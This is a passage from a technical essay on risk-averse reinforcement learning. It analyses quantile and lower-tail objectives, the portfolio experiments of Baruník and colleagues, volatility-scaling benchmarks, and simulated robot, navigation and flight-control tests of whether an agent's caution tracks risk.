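where f is again the density at the quantile. As τ falls, the numerator shrinks, but for a bell-shaped distribution f² shrinks faster, so the error grows. The table applies the formula to a normally distributed total reward with standard deviation σ.

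| τ | Runs below the quantile, out of 1,000 | Typical error with 1,000 runs | Runs needed to match the error at τ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.05σ | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.07σ | 1,500 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.12σ | 4,800 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.30σ | 30,000 |

The last row is optimistic because the formula assumes that many runs fall on both sides of the quantile. At τ = 0.001, 37% of batches of 1,000 runs contain no run below the true quantile. If the critic's estimate is right, the actor can learn nothing from such a batch.

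Switching to the lower-tail mean doesn't solve this, because the agent alternates between ignoring a rare failure and overreacting to it. Suppose a failure lowers the return by 1,000 and happens once in 10,000 runs, and that τ is 10%. About nine in ten batches of 1,000 runs contain no failure, so the failure has no effect on the estimated lower-tail mean. Most of the others contain one failure, which lowers the estimate by 10 instead of the correct 1.

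*Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) examines how much data a quantile critic needs when the policy is fixed and the number of states is finite. If the critic learns m evenly spaced quantiles from n samples of each action in each state, the error is at most of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. The lowest quantile is at level 1/(2m), so a critic with ten quantiles reaches down only to the 5th percentile. Reaching τ = 0.001 takes 500 quantiles, and keeping the same error bound then takes about 50 times as many samples.

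They also show that, with m fixed and a large sample, no other well-behaved estimator is more accurate. So, at least in their setting, a better algorithm can't make up for missing data unless it brings in outside knowledge. The usual error bars also call for caution, because they assume that errors follow a normal curve. The guaranteed bound on the gap between the two shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so cutting it to a tenth would take 10,000 times the data. Estimation is harder still while a policy is training, because each change to the actor makes earlier runs less relevant.

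One form of outside knowledge is a simulator with known probabilities. In a simulated market, Baruník and colleagues made their algorithm visit every possible next market regime from each state and then weighted each sample by the true probability of that regime. A designer could do the same for the server agent by triggering rare faults on purpose. Without the weights, the agent would train as though the rare faults were common. The method is weakest for new kinds of failure, because nobody knows their probabilities.

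An engineer can check a critic by counting how many fresh targets fall below its estimate. If the outcomes vary continuously and the estimate of the 10th percentile is right, about 100 of 1,000 targets should fall below it, and a count outside 81 to 119 is a warning. The check has almost no power at τ = 0.001, where any count from zero to three is unremarkable. With a step-by-step critic, the engineer must compare the estimates with one-step targets rather than total rewards. The total reward from a long run of ordinary steps rarely falls below a step-by-step estimate, so a comparison with totals would make the estimates look far too low even when the critic has learned correctly.

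### Rewards that jump

The derivation of the actor's rule and the proofs by Jiang and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues all assume a smooth distribution of outcomes. But AI agents often have rewards that jump from one value to another. The density is then zero between possible rewards and infinite at each of them, so dropping it from the formula is no longer harmless.

In a pass/fail task, the 10th percentile stays flat until the failure rate drops below 10%, so a method that measures it before and after a small change to the policy can't determine which way to adjust the policy. An engineer who sees only the 10th percentile can't tell whether an agent has cut its failure rate from 60% to 11% or learned nothing, so the training log should also include the failure rate.

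The actor's rule does better than the objective here because it reduces the chance of an outcome at or below the critic's estimate, even when the percentile doesn't move. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a failure rate of 60%, the estimate hovers around 0. It is at or above 0 about a sixth of the time, so a tenth of all outcomes count as bad. The actor learns to avoid failures during that time, at about a sixth of the speed it would if every failure counted. The lower-tail mean gives no such signal because it ignores successes.

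A safe action causes a more serious problem because its reward never varies. Suppose the server agent repairs half the time and asks half the time, and the critic's estimate is close to 5, the reward for asking. The table lists how often each action counts as bad.

| Server | Critic's estimate | Asking counts as bad | Repairing counts as bad | Actor moves towards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
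| Familiar | 4.9 | 0% | 4% | Asking |
| Familiar | 5.1 | 100% | 4% | Repairing |
| Unfamiliar | 4.9 | 0% | 12% | Asking |
| Unfamiliar | 5.1 | 100% | 12% | Repairing |

An error of 0.1 in the critic therefore determines what the actor learns, regardless of the difference between the servers. If the critic's estimate can move freely, it crosses 5 repeatedly and its errors cancel. The estimate is above 5 about 16% of the time on the familiar server and 8% on the unfamiliar one. Asking therefore counts as bad more often than repairing on the familiar server (16% against 4%) and less often on the unfamiliar one (8% against 12%), so the agent learns the right action for each.

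But a network that shares its weights between states may not be able to adjust its estimate for one state independently. If the estimate is slightly too high, the agent learns to repair unfamiliar servers, and if it is slightly too low, the agent learns to ask about familiar ones. Training runs that start from different random weights would therefore probably differ widely. Adding a little random noise to the reward for asking, with a spread somewhat wider than the critic's likely error, would make the switch between repairing and asking gradual instead of sudden.

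Ma and colleagues, like Moghimi and Ku, smooth the loss instead, so that small surprises move the estimate less than large ones. But if the smoothing covers surprises of up to 1, the estimate for a repair on the familiar server settles at about 6.63 instead of 6. If a designer set the reward for asking to 6.5 to make the agent ask about familiar servers, the agent would still repair them.

### Good strategies that training never finds

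A low-quantile actor learns from failures and does not respond directly to success. When the critic is accurate, the average push towards an action is proportional to τ minus the action's chance of a bad outcome. At τ = 0.1, an action that never goes wrong gets a push of 0.1, however high its return, while one that always goes wrong gets a push of −0.9. The actor can therefore abandon a bad action up to nine times as fast as it can adopt a good one.

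Maximising a low quantile can stop an agent from learning skills that take practice. Suppose a new server agent earns 5 for asking, while its repairs earn 10 on 70% of nights and 0 on the rest. With practice, the failures would fall to 3%. An agent that maximises the mean keeps repairing, because 7 is more than 5, and improves. An agent that maximises the 10th percentile learns to ask, because the 10th percentile for repairing is 0. As it repairs less often, it loses the chance to find out that repairs could become safe. The final policy looks prudent, and you can't tell from its logged 10th percentiles that a better one was possible.

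A designer could train the agent on the mean first and lower τ gradually once it has learned the basic skills. Comparing the result with a policy trained only on the mean would show how much reward is lost to caution. The designer could also have the agent treat actions it has seldom tried as good until it has evidence that they aren't. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) develops such an algorithm for the whole-run quantile in tasks of fixed length. In a simulator, the only loss from this optimism is time, but on live servers the agent would be trying its least familiar repairs on customers' data.

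Exploration also distorts the critic's estimates, because they include the results of the agent's random actions as well as the risk in the environment. If a training agent acts at random on 10% of visits to some state, and these random actions end badly, the 10th percentile for that state is the bad result, even if the agent's preferred action there is safe. The recursion passes this low value back to earlier states, so the agent learns to avoid a state that would be safe without exploration. The entropy bonus has a similar effect, because it rewards randomness. In the method of Ma and colleagues, the total that the critic estimates includes the bonus, so its 10th percentile no longer refers to the task's reward alone. Moghimi and Ku also offer versions that always choose the same action in the same state, and one reason they give is that randomness harms risk-averse policies. With the other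 methods, an engineer should turn exploration off and retrain the critic on the final policy before relying on its estimates.

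## The factor-portfolio test: did caution follow variance?

A low-quantile agent is useful only if it is more cautious when outcomes are more widely spread. An agent that is equally cautious everywhere also avoids some disasters, but it gives up reward on safe tasks. The June 2026 experiments of Baruník and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of agent, at least for investing. Their policies trained at τ = 0.1 took less risk than those trained at higher levels, but cut that risk only slightly when variance rose. A simple rule that divides each holding by its recent volatility did better.

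### A simulated market with three regimes

The first experiment uses a simulated market, where the true probabilities are known. In each period the policy divides its wealth between cash, which earns 0.1%, and two risky assets. The market is in a bull, neutral or bear regime, and the policy can observe which. Trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded. The cash shares in the table are averages over several training runs and over three versions of the market, which differ in how much time they spend in each regime.

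| | Bull | Neutral | Bear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riskier asset: average return | 0.40% | 0.30% | −0.90% |
| Riskier asset: standard deviation | 2.2% | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Calmer asset: average return | 0.30% | 0.28% | 0.30% |
| Calmer asset: standard deviation | 2.1% | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| Correlation between the two | 0.21 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Cash held at τ = 0.1 | 46% | 56% | 49% |
| Cash held at τ = 0.5 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
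| Cash held at τ = 0.9 | 19% | 25% | 20% |

(The average returns leave out a small carry-over from the previous period.)

Across all regimes, the policy held 50% in cash at τ = 0.1, 33% at τ = 0.5 and 21% at τ = 0.9, so lowering τ made it more cautious. The policy responded much less to the regime. The riskier asset's variance was ten times as high in the bear regime as in the bull regime, but at τ = 0.1 the cash share was only three percentage points higher.

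Part of the reason is that the calmer asset acts as a hedge in the bear regime, where it tends to rise when the riskier one falls. In that regime, the policy at τ = 0.1 holds 19% in the riskier asset and 32% in the calmer one. The portfolio's standard deviation is about 0.5%, compared with 0.9% in the bull regime and 1.2% in the neutral one. If the two assets were uncorrelated, the same holdings would have a standard deviation of 1.9%. The cash share is therefore a poor measure of risk in this market. Similarly, a tester who counted only how often the server agent asks for help would miss any risk it reduces by taking a backup before an uncertain repair.

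The bull and neutral regimes allow a cleaner comparison, since their average returns are nearly the same but their variances differ by a factor of more than three. From bull to neutral, the share in the two risky assets fell from 54% to 44% at τ = 0.1. Scaling the holdings inversely with variance would have cut that share by about 70%, to roughly 16%. The share also fell from 72% to 64% at τ = 0.5 and from 81% to 75% at τ = 0.9. These two policies serve as controls because, when returns are normally distributed, an investor who maximises the median has no reason to react to their spread, and one who maximises the 90th percentile should prefer a wider spread. Since the risky share fell under both, most of the ten-point drop at τ = 0.1 can't be attributed to the low quantile.

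The policy learned for τ = 0.1 is also far from the exact solution. In every regime, the 10th-percentile return of every mixture of the two risky assets is below the 0.1% that cash earns. The hedged mixture in the bear regime comes closest, at about −1.3%. An investor who always held cash would value all three regimes equally, so the prospect of a better regime would give no reason to take a risk now. Holding only cash therefore solves the step-by-step recursion, except perhaps after extreme returns, and the recursion has only one solution. The trained policy held half its wealth in cash. An untrained policy that split its money equally would have held a third, so training moved the policy about a quarter of the way to holding only cash. One likely cause of the shortfall is that the actor draws its weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which always gives every option a positive share. Training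 was also short, at ten episodes.

Baruník and colleagues cite the critic's estimates as evidence that each policy optimises its own quantile. The estimated 10th percentile is highest for the policy trained at τ = 0.1 (−0.68, against −0.91 and −1.21 for the other two), and the estimated 90th percentile is highest for the policy trained at τ = 0.9. This is weak evidence, because any policy that holds more cash has a narrower range of outcomes and would show the same pattern. Holding only cash would have produced a small gain at every percentile.

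### Volatility scaling as a yardstick

A learned policy should at least do better than a rule that needs no learning. The best-known one comes from Moreira and Muir (2017), in *Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, who set each month's exposure to

c/σ²,

where σ² is the variance of daily returns over the previous month and c is a constant that fixes the average exposure. If the variance doubles, the investor halves the holding. The rule works when two conditions hold. Volatility has to be predictable a month ahead, and higher volatility must not bring proportionally higher returns. Both were true of the US stock market from 1926 to 2015. One dollar invested under the rule grew to about $20,000, compared with about $4,000 for a dollar left in the market, and c was set so that the two had the same overall volatility. The rule's largest losses came in calm periods such as the 1960s, when it was taking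 the most risk.

Later studies disagree about whether investors can earn this extra return in practice. *On the performance of volatility-managed portfolios* (Cederburg, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2020) compared the Sharpe ratios (average return above the safe rate, divided by volatility) of scaled and unscaled versions of 103 stock-trading strategies. The scaled version had the higher ratio in 53 cases and the unscaled version in 50. The paper also found that investors who combined the two versions, using only past data to set the weights, did worse in 72 of the 103 cases than if they had ignored the scaled version.

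The results are better when the rule covers several strategies at once. *A Multifactor Perspective on Volatility-Managed Portfolios* (DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal, 2024) lets the weight on each of nine strategies respond differently to market volatility. This raised the Sharpe ratio by 13% after trading costs, in data not used to set the weights. *Volatility Managed Multi-Factor Portfolios* (Reschenhofer and Zechner, 2025) reports further improvements from adding the volatility implied by option prices.

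Most of this dispute concerns returns, so it matters little to someone who wants a cautious agent. *Is there an edge in volatility-managed portfolios?*, which covers 153 strategies, finds only small and statistically insignificant gains in Sharpe ratios. Scaling mainly lowered volatility, and the strategies with the worst downside risk benefited most. The designer of a cautious agent wants lower volatility, so the rule is a fair benchmark even if it earns nothing extra.

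### Eleven factors and no cash

For the test on market data, Baruník and colleagues used daily returns on eleven factors. Each factor is a standard portfolio, usually one that buys one group of stocks and sells another short. Six are common in finance research: the whole market, company size, value, profitability, investment and momentum. The other five represent industries, such as health and manufacturing.

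The policies were trained on the first five years of data and tested on the next two. Those two years were then added to the training data, the policies were retrained, and the process repeated until the data ran out. The test blocks cover about 7,700 trading days, or 31 years. The portfolio weights could not be negative and had to add up to one.

The last condition rules out holding cash, so a policy can be cautious only by moving money from one factor to another. An AI agent would be in a similar position if it could choose between several ways to repair a server but could not ask for help.

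The condition that the weights add up to one also weakens the second of the two benchmarks. The first is a static portfolio whose weights gave the best trade-off between mean and variance in the training data. The second, market-level scaling, follows DeMiguel and colleagues in making the exposure to each factor depend on the volatility of the whole market. If high volatility halves every exposure, rescaling the weights to meet the condition restores them all. This version can therefore shift money between factors, but it cannot serve the main purpose of volatility scaling, which is to reduce the total at risk.

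| | Static | Market-level scaling | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average yearly return | 7.96% | 8.81% | 7.10% | 8.63% | 9.46% |
| Yearly volatility | 9.21% | 13.32% | 7.59% | 10.11% | 11.92% |
| Lower-tail mean, worst 5% | −1.36% | −2.02% | −1.13% | −1.51% | −1.79% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 21.39% | 35.26% | 21.28% | 27.02% | 33.34% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

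The published note to these results describes the lower-tail mean as an average over the worst months, but the figures must refer to days. A yearly volatility of 7.59% is about 0.48% a day or 2.2% a month. If returns are normally distributed, the average of the worst 5% is about 2.06 standard deviations below the mean. That would be a loss of roughly 1% for daily returns and at least 4% for monthly ones, so the reported loss of 1.13% fits daily returns.

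Risk and average return both fall with τ across the three policies, as the theory predicts. The policy trained at τ = 0.1 has the best Sharpe ratio of the five portfolios. Market-level scaling is a weak benchmark because it has the worst Sharpe ratio and is more volatile than the static portfolio it is supposed to improve on. Baruník and colleagues attribute this to noisy measurements of daily volatility.

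The low-quantile policy at τ = 0.1 has a modest advantage over the static portfolio. For all five portfolios, the lower-tail mean is between 2.3 and 2.4 times the daily standard deviation. The policy therefore had smaller losses because its returns varied less overall, and the shape of its lower tail was no better. An investor holding 83% of the static portfolio and 17% cash would have had the same lower-tail mean, with an average return of about 6.6% above the safe rate compared with the policy's 7.1%. The policy's largest fall from a peak was practically the same as the static portfolio's. This is less surprising for an objective applied to each day separately, since a long decline can consist of many slightly bad days.

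### When markets became volatile

Baruník and colleagues also looked separately at the fifth of days that followed the most volatile 21-day periods. On those days the low quantile did better than market-level scaling. The 10th percentile of the return over the next 21 trading days was 2.27 percentage points higher at τ = 0.1, compared with 1.53 points higher over all days. Much of the gap reflects the difference in average risk, since two normally distributed returns with the means and volatilities in the table would have monthly 10th percentiles about 2 points apart. The policy trained at τ = 0.9 did not improve the quantile it was trained on. Its 90th percentile was slightly lower than the benchmark's, both over all days and on volatile ones.

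In four market crises, the policies again finished in the expected order.

| Total return | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dot-com bust | 16.9% | 0.7% | −9.4% |
| Global financial crisis | −17.9% | −24.6% | −31.1% |
| Covid crash | −13.4% | −17.4% | −19.1% |
| 2022 bear market | −4.2% | −7.9% | −12.4% |

Baruník and colleagues tested whether the policies achieved this by avoiding the factors with the worst recent losses. For each day, they fitted a line that relates a factor's weight (relative to its weight under market-level scaling) to the average size of its recent large losses. A negative slope means the policy held relatively less of the factors whose large losses were worse.

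| Slope | All days | Days when volatility rose | Most volatile fifth of days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ = 0.1 | −0.059 | −0.059 | −0.070 |
| τ = 0.5 | −0.036 | −0.036 | −0.045 |
| τ = 0.9 | −0.022 | −0.021 | −0.030 |

The slope is steepest at τ = 0.1, so the low-quantile policy did choose factors with milder losses. This is a success for the objective, since nobody told the policy which factors those were. But a policy that always held the same calm factors would also have a negative slope. A reaction to volatility would appear as a difference between the columns, and that difference is small. The slope is unchanged on days when volatility rose and about a fifth steeper on the most volatile days. The slopes at τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.9 steepened by about as much in absolute terms, so this reaction is not specific to the low quantile.

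Factor-level scaling is a harder benchmark and a clearer test. It starts from the static portfolio's weights, divides each one by that factor's own recent volatility, and rescales the results to add up to one. If two factors each start at 50% and the volatility of one doubles, its weight falls to 33% and the other's rises to 67%. Baruník and colleagues call this benchmark deliberately demanding, though it needs no training beyond the static portfolio and takes only a few lines of code.

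On the calmest fifth of days, the low-quantile policy and factor-level scaling were almost indistinguishable. When the scaled portfolio moved 1%, the policy moved 1% in the same direction on average, and their lower-tail means differed by 0.03 percentage points. On the most volatile fifth, the policy moved 1.39% for every 1% move in the scaled portfolio, and its lower-tail mean was 0.69 percentage points a day worse. From the calmest days to the most volatile, the lower-tail loss grew by a factor of 2.3 for the policy trained at τ = 0.1 and 1.5 under factor-level scaling. It grew by a factor of 2.2 for the static portfolio, which doesn't react to volatility.

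The policy earned about 1.5 percentage points a year more than factor-level scaling on volatile days, but that is no more than one would expect from the extra risk. It also did worse than factor-level scaling in three of the four crises, falling about 11% behind in the financial crisis.

Baruník and colleagues repeated the test with a different set of eleven factors, including strategies based on options and on low-risk stocks. They describe the results as materially similar. The table gives the lower-tail loss for one day.

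| | Calmest fifth of days | Most volatile fifth | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static | 0.47% | 1.23% | 2.6 times |
| Market-level scaling | 0.71% | 1.45% | 2.0 times |
| Factor-level scaling | 0.46% | 0.93% | 2.0 times |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.43% | 1.15% | 2.7 times |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.44% | 1.18% | 2.7 times |
| τ = 0.9 | 0.46% | 1.21% | 2.6 times |

The three policies nearly coincide here, so the choice of τ made almost no difference. Both scaling rules limited the growth of losses better than any of the policies, although market-level scaling started from a higher level and still had the largest losses. (One published table for this set has a column headed as the volatility-managed benchmark that makes it look as though market-level scaling protected best. The differences reported in two other tables show that the column contains factor-level scaling. The market-level figures above follow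 from those differences.)

The objective itself probably did not cause the weak response. Factor-level scaling was limited to the same long-only mixtures as the policies, so a mixture with milder losses was available to them on volatile days. A policy that had fully optimised the 10th percentile of daily returns should have found that mixture or a better one. As in the simulated market, the learned policy did not fully optimise its objective.

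The way the inputs were prepared may have contributed. To avoid using future data, the program expresses each input relative to its mean and standard deviation over the previous 60 days. After about three months of turmoil, high volatility therefore gives the policy roughly the same inputs as normal volatility. Engineers often standardise the inputs of AI agents in a similar way, and they should check that the standardised inputs still distinguish a dangerous environment from a safe one. This can't explain the simulated results, because in the simulation the policy observed the regime directly.

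The October 2025 version of the paper includes two smaller experiments, both with data from June 2016 to December 2022. In the first, the policies divided money between three funds that hold low-volatility, high-momentum and high-quality stocks respectively. They put 46% in the low-volatility fund at τ = 0.1 and 16% at τ = 0.9. The lower-tail loss at τ = 0.1 was 2.72% a day, hardly better than the 2.81% from an equal split. In the second experiment, with ten industry portfolios, the lower-tail loss at τ = 0.1 was 2.73%. The portfolio with the lowest variance in past data had a slightly smaller loss, 2.67%, but earned about 1.5 percentage points less a year.

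Baruník and colleagues also raised the trading cost for the three funds from 0.01% to 0.2%. At τ = 0.1, the share in the low-volatility fund fell from 60% to 49%, and the share in the momentum fund rose from 30% to 39%. They interpret this shift as a way to preserve returns after costs. Designers sometimes penalise an agent for changing course so that it doesn't switch back and forth. This result is a reason to test whether such a penalty also makes the agent less cautious.

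### Plotting exposure against variance

These experiments suggest a direct test for any agent that is supposed to be cautious. The tester varies the spread of outcomes while holding the mean fixed, and plots how much the agent stakes on the risky option against that spread. If the mean also changed, an agent that ignores risk could look cautious. In the simulated bear regime, for example, the riskier asset loses money on average, so an investor who cared only about the mean would also sell it.

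The server agent can install the patch on any number of a hundred machines, with the same result on all of them. Suppose the reward per patched machine is normally distributed with a mean of 8, and leaving a machine for an engineer earns 5. An agent that exactly maximises the 10th percentile patches every machine if the standard deviation is below (8 − 5)/1.2816 = 2.34, and none if it is above that. The last column shows a scaling rule that patches all the machines at a standard deviation of 1.5 and then reduces the number in proportion to variance.

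| Standard deviation | Machines patched, exact τ = 0.1 | Machines patched, scaling rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.0 | 100 | 56 |
| 2.3 | 100 | 43 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 36 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 25 |
| 4.0 | 0 | 14 |

A trained agent will probably produce something between a step and a slope. A flat line, such as 50 machines at every standard deviation, would be worrying. An agent like that would have fewer bad outcomes than a bolder one, so it would look cautious in a report that listed only its average reward and lower-tail mean. The portfolio policies came close to this pattern. They differed clearly in average risk, at least with the first set of factors, but not much in how they responded to changes in risk.

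The test also needs a control, such as the same agent trained on the mean or the median. If the control retreats as much as the low-quantile agent when the spread grows, the low quantile isn't responsible for the retreat. The tester should choose the constant in the scaling rule so that the rule and the agent have the same average exposure across all the tests. Otherwise, whichever takes less risk overall will have milder losses, whether or not it takes less risk at the right times.

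The tester should also hold constant everything else that affects a low quantile, including the reward for the safe action and the chance of unrelated failures such as power cuts. If the agent can hedge, such as by making a backup, the tester should record the spread of its actual outcomes as well as the number of machines it patches.

A second round of tests can hold the mean and variance fixed and change only the shape of the distribution, as in the earlier pair of assets with different lower tails. The scaling rule makes the same choice for both assets in such a pair, while a low-quantile agent should take the risk only where the 10th percentile is higher than the safe reward. These tests could therefore show whether a learned low-quantile policy has enough of an advantage to justify training it.

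The scaling rule also needs a forecast of the variance. An investor can estimate it from last month's prices, but an agent on an unfamiliar server has no such record. In testing, the tester can give the rule the true variance of each task, which makes it a stricter standard than it would be in use. If the agent's line is flat even when its inputs contain the same information, lowering τ is unlikely to help, because it would mostly move the whole line down. The engineer should first check whether the policy has trained for long enough and whether the standardised inputs still show how widely outcomes vary.

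## Tests on simulated control, robots and driving

The portfolio policies took less risk at a low τ but hardly reacted when variance rose. Robots and vehicles allow a clearer test, because an experimenter can put the risk in one place and see whether the agent avoids that place or slows down everywhere. Several agents did avoid the risky place, often with little loss of average reward. But nearly all optimised the lower-tail mean or a similar measure instead of a plain quantile, and most of the failures were too common to test whether optimising a quantile would miss rare ones.

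Simulated robots need added randomness before caution matters. Jiang and colleagues point out that a well-trained robot policy usually gets nearly the same total reward on every run, so its 10th percentile is close to its mean. They tested their whole-run quantile method on investment and inventory problems, where markets and customers make the results vary. Researchers who work with robots usually add an occasional random penalty for risky behaviour.

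Plain quantiles are also harder to learn. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues note that a quantile can change abruptly when the probabilities change slightly. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) replaces the quantile with a smoother function for this reason. It also describes learning a quantile objective from experience as much less well understood than planning with known probabilities. Quantile and CVaR objectives can also be combined, as in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026).

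### Comparing the risk settings

If total reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, each measure in these experiments equals the mean minus a fixed multiple of σ. A quantile has the same form, so matching the multiples gives a rough conversion between a measure and a quantile. One of the measures, the Wang measure, averages all outcomes but gives the bad ones more weight.

| Task | Measure optimised | Subtracted from the mean | Equivalent quantile |
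| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running robots | 20% mean, 80% lower-tail mean (worst 20%) | 1.12σ | 13th percentile |
| HIV treatment | 40% mean, 60% lower-tail mean (worst 10%) | 1.05σ | 15th percentile |
| Danger zone, strict | Lower-tail mean (worst 10%) | 1.75σ | 4th percentile |
| Danger zone, medium | Lower-tail mean (worst 25%) | 1.27σ | 10th percentile |
| Danger zone, mild | Wang measure, 0.75 | 0.75σ | 23rd percentile |
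| Aircraft | Wang measure, 0.5 | 0.5σ | 31st percentile |

An experiment with the lower-tail mean of the worst 25% is therefore good evidence about the τ = 0.1 quantile under ordinary noise. It is poor evidence about rare failures, because they reduce the lower-tail mean but may not change the quantile.

### Robots with a speed limit

Moghimi and Ku added random penalties to three simulated robots. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, has a 10% chance of losing 70 units of reward on each step at a speed above 4, and a run lasts 200 steps. Hopper and Walker2D have a 10% chance of losing 50 and 30 units, respectively, on each step while they lean too far. Leaning twice that far counts as a fall and ends the run. In a fourth task, the agent chooses doses of two HIV drugs every 20 days for 1,000 simulated days, and the drugs' effectiveness varies at random.

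In the table, a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy 100. Each cell gives the average score, then the average over the worst 20% of runs (10% for HIV). TD3 is a standard actor-critic method, and DSAC is the distributional method of Ma and colleagues.

| Task | TD3, mean | TD3, whole-run tail measure | DSAC, mean | DSAC, tail measure recalculated in each state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
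| HalfCheetah | 82 / 76 | 98 / 93 | 81 / 68 | 79 / 70 |
| Hopper | 100 / 95 | 101 / 99 | 62 / 53 | 54 / 47 |
| Walker2D | 82 / 67 | 97 / 94 | 76 / 31 | 80 / 27 |
| HIV treatment | 72 / 45 | 100 / 54 | 81 / 28 | 88 / 31 |

With the whole-run measure, TD3 improved on both numbers in all four tasks. Moghimi and Ku do not report how fast HalfCheetah ran, but the scores allow an estimate. If the robot exceeded the limit on one step per run, the worst fifth of runs would average 28 units of reward less than the average over all runs. The gap for the whole-run agent is 31 units, so it can hardly have exceeded the limit more than once or twice per run. It also received about 3.2 units per step. Because the simulator's ordinary reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, its average speed was at least about 3.2. The agent seems to have run close to the limit without crossing it, and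 a designer would want this selective caution. The TD3 agent that maximised the mean also mostly stayed below the limit, but it received only about 2.7 units per step.

This doesn't show that the tail measure caused the improvement. A step just above the limit loses 7 units on average and gains almost nothing, so staying below the limit also improves the mean. Besides its different objective, the cautious TD3 agent has a distributional critic and a policy that receives the reward so far, which the other TD3 agent lacks.

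In a better test, the two objectives have different optimal policies. *Value Flows* (2025) uses a machine-replacement problem with 11 states, in which the rewards vary widely only near the end. The policy with the highest mean reward never replaces the machine and accepts the risk. Ordinary Q-learning, which maximises the mean, settled on that policy immediately and never learned a cautious one.

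In the HIV task, the cautious TD3 agent's outcomes were more spread out than those of the agent that maximised the mean. The gap between its average and its worst tenth was 47 points, compared with 27 for the other agent. It did better in bad runs because it treated patients better in general, and there is no sign that it acted more cautiously. An operator who looked only at the lower-tail mean would have mistaken this general improvement for caution.

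The two DSAC columns are easier to compare because they differ mainly in the objective. Recalculating the tail measure in each state helped slightly in the HIV task, lowered both numbers for Hopper and had mixed effects on the other two robots. Moghimi and Ku suggest that applying the measure at every step makes the agent too conservative in long runs. This is consistent with how allowances for bad luck add up over many steps, but the results are weak evidence for it because the Hopper and Walker2D scores varied by 12 to 29 points between training runs.

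### Going round a danger zone

Ma and colleagues tested DSAC on a navigation task in which a moving point has to reach a goal in one corner of a square with a circular danger zone in the middle. The chance of a penalty is 10% at the centre of the zone, 3.7% halfway out and 0.2% at the edge. The penalty is 10 units, and the agent also loses a little reward for every step. In a harder version, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant has to learn to walk as well as navigate, and the penalty is 200.

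| Objective | Point: average | Point: worst 10% | Ant: average | Ant: worst 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | −7.20 | −13.61 | −442 | −813 |
| Wang measure, 0.75 | −7.12 | −11.28 | −384 | −651 |
| Lower-tail mean, worst 25% | −7.13 | −11.04 | −427 | −776 |
| Lower-tail mean, worst 10% | −7.35 | −10.80 | −920 | −1,623 |

The moving point learned to be cautious in the right place. In the plotted paths, the agents that optimised the lower-tail mean mostly curve round the zone, while the paths of the mean-maximising agent spread more widely. An agent that slowed down everywhere would have lost reward on every run. The strictest agent gave up only 0.15 units on average, about 2%, and gained 2.81 in its worst tenth of runs. (The average for the mean-maximising agent itself varied by about 0.14 between training runs.)

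The agent trained on the strictest objective did not learn to finish the Ant task in three million training steps, and its worst tenth of runs was twice as bad as that of the agent that ignored risk. Ma and colleagues explain that an objective focused on the worst runs gives too little weight to the good ones, which discourages exploration. An actor trained on a quantile has the same weakness.

The mildest objective, the Wang measure, gave the best average and the best results in the worst tenth of runs. Another mild measure, the mean minus the typical downside deviation, came second on both. A designer who cares about the worst tenth of runs may therefore get better results by training on a milder measure, at least while the agent still has basic skills to learn.

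### An aircraft near the stall

The most convincing example of selective caution comes from an older experiment at Delft University of Technology. In *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Seres, Liu and van Kampen (2023) trained ten agents of each kind to steer a simulated Cessna Citation II, a small business jet. The agents had to follow target angles for pitch and roll, and lost reward in proportion to the error.

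| Agent | Average total reward | Standard deviation | Tracking error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary critic, maximises the mean | −149 | 177 | 12.5 |
| Distributional critic, maximises the mean | −122 | 32 | 12.4 |
| Distributional critic, Wang measure | −118 | 31 | 12.0 |

Nearly all of the reduction in spread came from the distributional critic, and adding risk aversion lowered the standard deviation only from 32 to 31. The same could be true of Moghimi and Ku's robots, because the cautious TD3 agent had a distributional critic and the agent it was compared with did not. Comparing a low-tail agent with a distributional agent trained on the mean would show what the low-tail objective contributes.

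In ordinary flight the two distributional agents behaved similarly. Seres and colleagues then tested them on a manoeuvre that pushed the aircraft towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. After 60 seconds the target pitch rose to 45 degrees, which the aircraft could not reach without stalling. The agent that maximised the mean kept pulling up, began to oscillate and lost altitude. The risk-averse agent held its angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) at 10 degrees and kept climbing steadily. Until then it had collected more reward than the other agent, but it finished with less because it no longer followed the target pitch.

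This is close to what the operator of the server agent wants. The aircraft agent did its job normally in normal conditions and accepted a worse score once they became dangerous. Nobody had told it about stalls or penalised them. Its caution came from the critic, which predicted a wider range of outcomes near the stall. The agents had little experience of such conditions, and they could not observe airspeed or altitude, so the same readings could lead to quite different results.

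The evidence covers only one simulated manoeuvre, and the risk setting was mild. A stall was almost certain if the agent kept pulling up, so this wasn't a test of rare failures. Seres and colleagues cite 2022 work by Liu and others in which risk-sensitive distributional agents made drone navigation safer in uncertain surroundings.

### Crowded spaces and road junctions

A moving robot can reduce risk by slowing down, so its travel time is a useful measure of caution. *DiffCVaR* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a barrier function, a constraint that rules out actions likely to bring the robot too close to an obstacle. It uses the lower-tail mean in this constraint rather than in the reward. One test used 30 obstacles, which was outside the training conditions.

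| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Average time | Average total reward |
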